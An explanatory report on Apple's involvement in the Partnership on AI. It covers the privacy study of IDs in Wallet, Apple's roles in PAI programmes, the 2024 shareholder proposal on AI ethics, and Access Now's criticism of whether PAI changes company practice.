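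Partnership on AI's *How to Analyze Data while Preserving User Privacy*, the post announcing the paper, describes the assessment as one part of a wider effort at Apple. Apple also tested the feature with users before release, followed its existing guidelines on inclusive and accessible design, and held roundtable discussions. The white paper lists state authorities and outside vendors as the participants in those roundtables. It does not list community groups among them, though it recommends involving such groups in the design of queries.

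PAI planned to continue the work with guidelines on collecting demographic data and to release them for public comment in February 2024. In January 2025, it published a post about using these guidelines to create equitable AI systems.

Apple's researchers were still discussing the white paper in 2026. Apple (2026) lists it among 24 publications, most of them technical papers, discussed at a two-day workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning that year. In another paper on the list, Ganev and colleagues argue that differential privacy affects groups unequally when companies use it to produce synthetic data, a concern similar to the white paper's about small groups. Apple does not report what participants said about either paper or mention any change to IDs in Wallet.

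## What the membership changed at Apple and at PAI

Apart from the identity-card study, Apple's known involvement in PAI's work was mostly through Jerremy Holland, who advised PAI's project on documenting AI systems and belonged to the working group for its 2023 guidance to AI developers. There is no public record of Apple publishing an account of how it applied PAI's advice, as some other companies did.

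### Apple in PAI's programmes

ABOUT ML is a PAI project that develops ways of documenting machine learning systems so that outsiders can learn, for example, what data went into them. PAI lists Holland among the project's 35 advisers, along with people from Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. The advisers may have had little to do, since PAI mentions only sending them updates and inviting them to take part. The project also had a five-person steering committee, with two members from IBM, two from Microsoft and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three pilots in 2022 looked at practices at Intuit, Biologit and the United Nations' humanitarian office.

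Holland probably had a larger role in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can build many different products on them. PAI sorts the models by how capable they are and how they are released, and recommends up to 22 guidelines for each combination. The guidelines include testing a model for bias and misuse before release, and publishing a "key ingredient list" with details such as its architecture, computing power and training data.

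PAI names 15 members of the working group behind the guidance, including "Jerremy Holland, Apple" and employees of every other founding company except Amazon. PAI says the text does not represent the views of individual contributors or their organisations. The list therefore shows that an Apple research director took part, but not what Holland argued for, and it doesn't commit Apple to following the guidance.

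PAI's press release for the guidance did not name Apple (Partnership on AI, 2023). It gave eleven examples of institutions whose experts PAI had consulted, including Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Six board members endorsed the guidance in the release. PAI gave the employers of five of them but identified the sixth, Holland, only as its board chair. This may be because Holland had become chair 20 days earlier and spoke "on behalf of the board".

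PAI asked for a firmer commitment from supporters of *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, its framework for images, video and audio that AI has generated or altered. They had to take part in meetings and submit a case study on applying the framework to a problem of their own. PAI does not audit or certify supporters.

Eighteen organisations signed up to PAI's Synthetic Media Framework. According to *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, the ten launch supporters included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, but none of PAI's founding companies. Meta, Microsoft and Google joined later, and each submitted a case study. In *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action*, Eric Horvitz said Microsoft "endorses" the framework.

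No public record was found of Apple joining PAI's synthetic media framework, although the framework covers app stores like Apple's. PAI counts them among the "builders of technology and infrastructure", which it asks to publish a policy on the ethical use of their technology and to give people who make synthetic media ways to disclose it. Amazon and IBM are not among the 18 supporters either, so Apple's absence was not unusual for a founding company.

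The table compares the founding companies' roles in the three programmes. The last column covers other PAI advice that PAI says the company has used.

| Company | ABOUT ML | 2023 guidance | Synthetic media case study | Other PAI advice used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Apple | Adviser | Working group | None found | None found |
| Google and DeepMind | Advisers | Working group | Yes | Advice on data work (DeepMind, 2022) |
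| IBM | Steering committee | Working group | None found | None found |
| Meta | Advisers | Working group | Yes | Norms for publishing research (2022) |
| Microsoft | Steering committee | Working group | Yes | None found |

The case studies are better evidence of openness than of PAI's influence. According to PAI's summaries, Meta changed how it labels AI-made content because of user feedback, and Google based its approach on its own research. Microsoft described how LinkedIn gives users more context about images and video. In Partnership on AI (2024), Horvitz connected this work to C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from. PAI doesn't credit the framework with the decision in any of these summaries. But all three companies publicly explained a product decision in answer to questions PAI set. Apple's nearest equivalent is the identity-card study, which PAI's staff wrote.

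That study is also the clearest sign of Apple's influence on PAI, because PAI followed it with its guidelines on demographic data, which it still featured in its report on 2025. A problem Apple faced with one iPhone feature thus helped shape advice for the whole industry, though PAI's researchers were already interested in fairness and may well have written the guidelines anyway.

### PAI in Apple's documents

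A public email shows that PAI's 2023 guidance reached at least two people at Apple. On 24 October 2023, PAI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, announced the guidance in an email that began "Dear PAI Partner" and was sent to Holland's Apple address. The next day Singer, another Apple employee, forwarded it with only the comment "FYI" to a group address at Apple and to a public mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards (Singer, 2023, *Introducing Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*).

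The email does not show that anyone at Apple sent PAI comments on the guidance or changed a model because of it. Finlay had asked recipients to share the news with their networks, and Singer may just have been doing that. The white paper's place on the list for Apple's 2026 privacy workshop does not show that Apple did either, since researchers can discuss a paper without acting on it.

In the same month, Apple tried to keep a shareholder proposal about its AI ethics off the ballot for its 2024 annual meeting. Investment funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, had proposed that Apple report on its use of AI in its business operations and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 23 October, one day before PAI released its guidance, Apple's lawyers argued that the proposal dealt with ordinary business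 and would let shareholders micromanage the company. The SEC (2024) later made the letter public.

The funds had raised discrimination and job losses as possible effects of AI. Apple's lawyers answered that the company already had "robust policies and procedures" for such problems, whether or not AI was involved. They cited two general company policies as examples, the Business Conduct Policy and the human rights policy Apple's board had adopted in 2020, and did not mention PAI in that passage.

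The regulator's staff rejected Apple's argument in January 2024. The proposal went to a vote and won 37.53% support, according to *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, an entry in a database run by PRI, an international network of investors. Candriam, an asset manager that backed the proposal, said Apple's existing guidelines broadly covered the social issues but did not specifically address the harm AI could do. It also said some of Apple's peers had committed to reducing such risks. Anima, another investor, said Apple disclosed too little for shareholders to judge the risks. Neither investor mentioned Apple's membership of PAI.

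Apple's position did not contradict PAI's guidance, which covers the release of foundation models, not a company's use of AI in its own operations. It is harder to reconcile with PAI's tenet on accountability to a broad range of stakeholders, though Apple could reply that a shareholder vote is the wrong way to provide it. Apple's 2026 ballot had no AI-related proposals, according to Manifest, a shareholder voting service.

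### Access Now's resignation

Critics of bodies like PAI suspect that companies gain a reputation for responsibility by joining and then carry on as before. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation and PAI member, gave this suspicion some support when it resigned in October 2020.

Access Now had been a member for about a year and had reservations from the start. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards alongside them. It hoped to help create ways to hold companies accountable for harm to human rights.

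In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Access Now had learned from talking to other members, but had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with PAI on policy. It wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on some uses of AI, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It had concluded that members' views differed too widely for PAI's publications to match those positions.

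The policy disagreement is weak evidence about whether PAI works. PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigned against it. They were unlikely to agree on a ban, but PAI could still have improved companies' conduct in other ways. The complaint about companies' attitudes is more damaging, since PAI exists to improve their practices. But Access Now named no company and gave no examples in its letter, and a year may be too short to see large companies change.

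PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, said in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI decides case by case whether taking a position is the best use of its influence.

Lyons also argued that corporate members were already making "incremental choices" because of their work with PAI, and cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake-detection contest that PAI oversaw. This is weak evidence, because a company can take part in a contest without changing its products. Lyons said that PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced companies too, but would not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether Apple was one of them.

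### PAI's later evidence

PAI can now point to more specific results. On its tenth-anniversary page, it reports that Google DeepMind adopted its data enrichment recommendations in 2022. Data enrichment is human work to prepare or check data for AI, such as labelling images, and PAI's advice includes paying workers more than the local living wage. This is probably PAI's best example, because a named company adopted specific advice that affects how it treats people. PAI also reports that Meta cited its publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model, the same year. The citation is weaker evidence because it doesn't show that the norms changed how Meta released the model.

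PAI also says conversations among its members at a 2019 meeting inspired the coalition behind the C2PA standard. If so, this may be PAI's widest effect on industry, but it is hard to tell whether the coalition would have formed without the meeting.

D-ID, a supporter of the synthetic media framework, gave one of the most concrete accounts of using it. The company had used AI video to give a voice to murdered victims of domestic violence, who could not consent. It said the framework had guided it to work with the victims' families, domestic violence experts and a law firm. Most of this evidence comes from PAI or from companies describing their own conduct, and they have little reason to publicise cases where the advice made no difference.

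The identity-card study appears among the "Stories of Impact" on an older version of PAI's front page. PAI says there that it worked "in partnership with Apple" on the study, but does not mention any change Apple made as a result.

### How far the criticism applies to Apple

Access Now's main complaint fits the public evidence on Apple fairly well. No public record was found of Apple adopting PAI's guidance, as DeepMind did for its data work, or changing a product because of it. PAI may still have influenced Apple privately. Holland could have brought ideas back from the working groups, and Apple's staff could have picked some up from PAI's researchers during the identity-card study. Apple's secrecy makes such an influence harder to detect, but is not evidence of one.

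The study partly addresses Access Now's complaint about consultation, because its workshops let people from civil society discuss a method that Apple was using. But Access Now had asked for companies to consult civil society systematically, and this was a single project about one feature, run by PAI rather than Apple.

The suspicion that companies join PAI for their reputation fits Apple less well. Gruber did present the membership in 2017 as good for Apple and its customers. But Apple missed an easy opportunity to improve its image with the 2023 guidance. It got less publicity from the guidance than Meta or Microsoft did, even though its research director helped write it and chaired PAI's board.

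By 2020, PAI had also done little on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies, a subject that was uncomfortable for Apple. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had produced no research on it and had no steering committee for it. The week before, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four were founding members of PAI and had an interest in avoiding the subject. There is no evidence that any of them asked PAI to avoid it, and PAI had already started a project on sharing the wealth from AI more equally.

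PAI may soon collect better evidence on what its members do. In 2026 it announced a public Progress Hub, where organisations will report their actions and the results, and a yearly report on whether those actions are working. People from outside PAI's membership will help guide the report. But contributing to the hub is voluntary, so it will reveal little about Apple unless Apple takes part.
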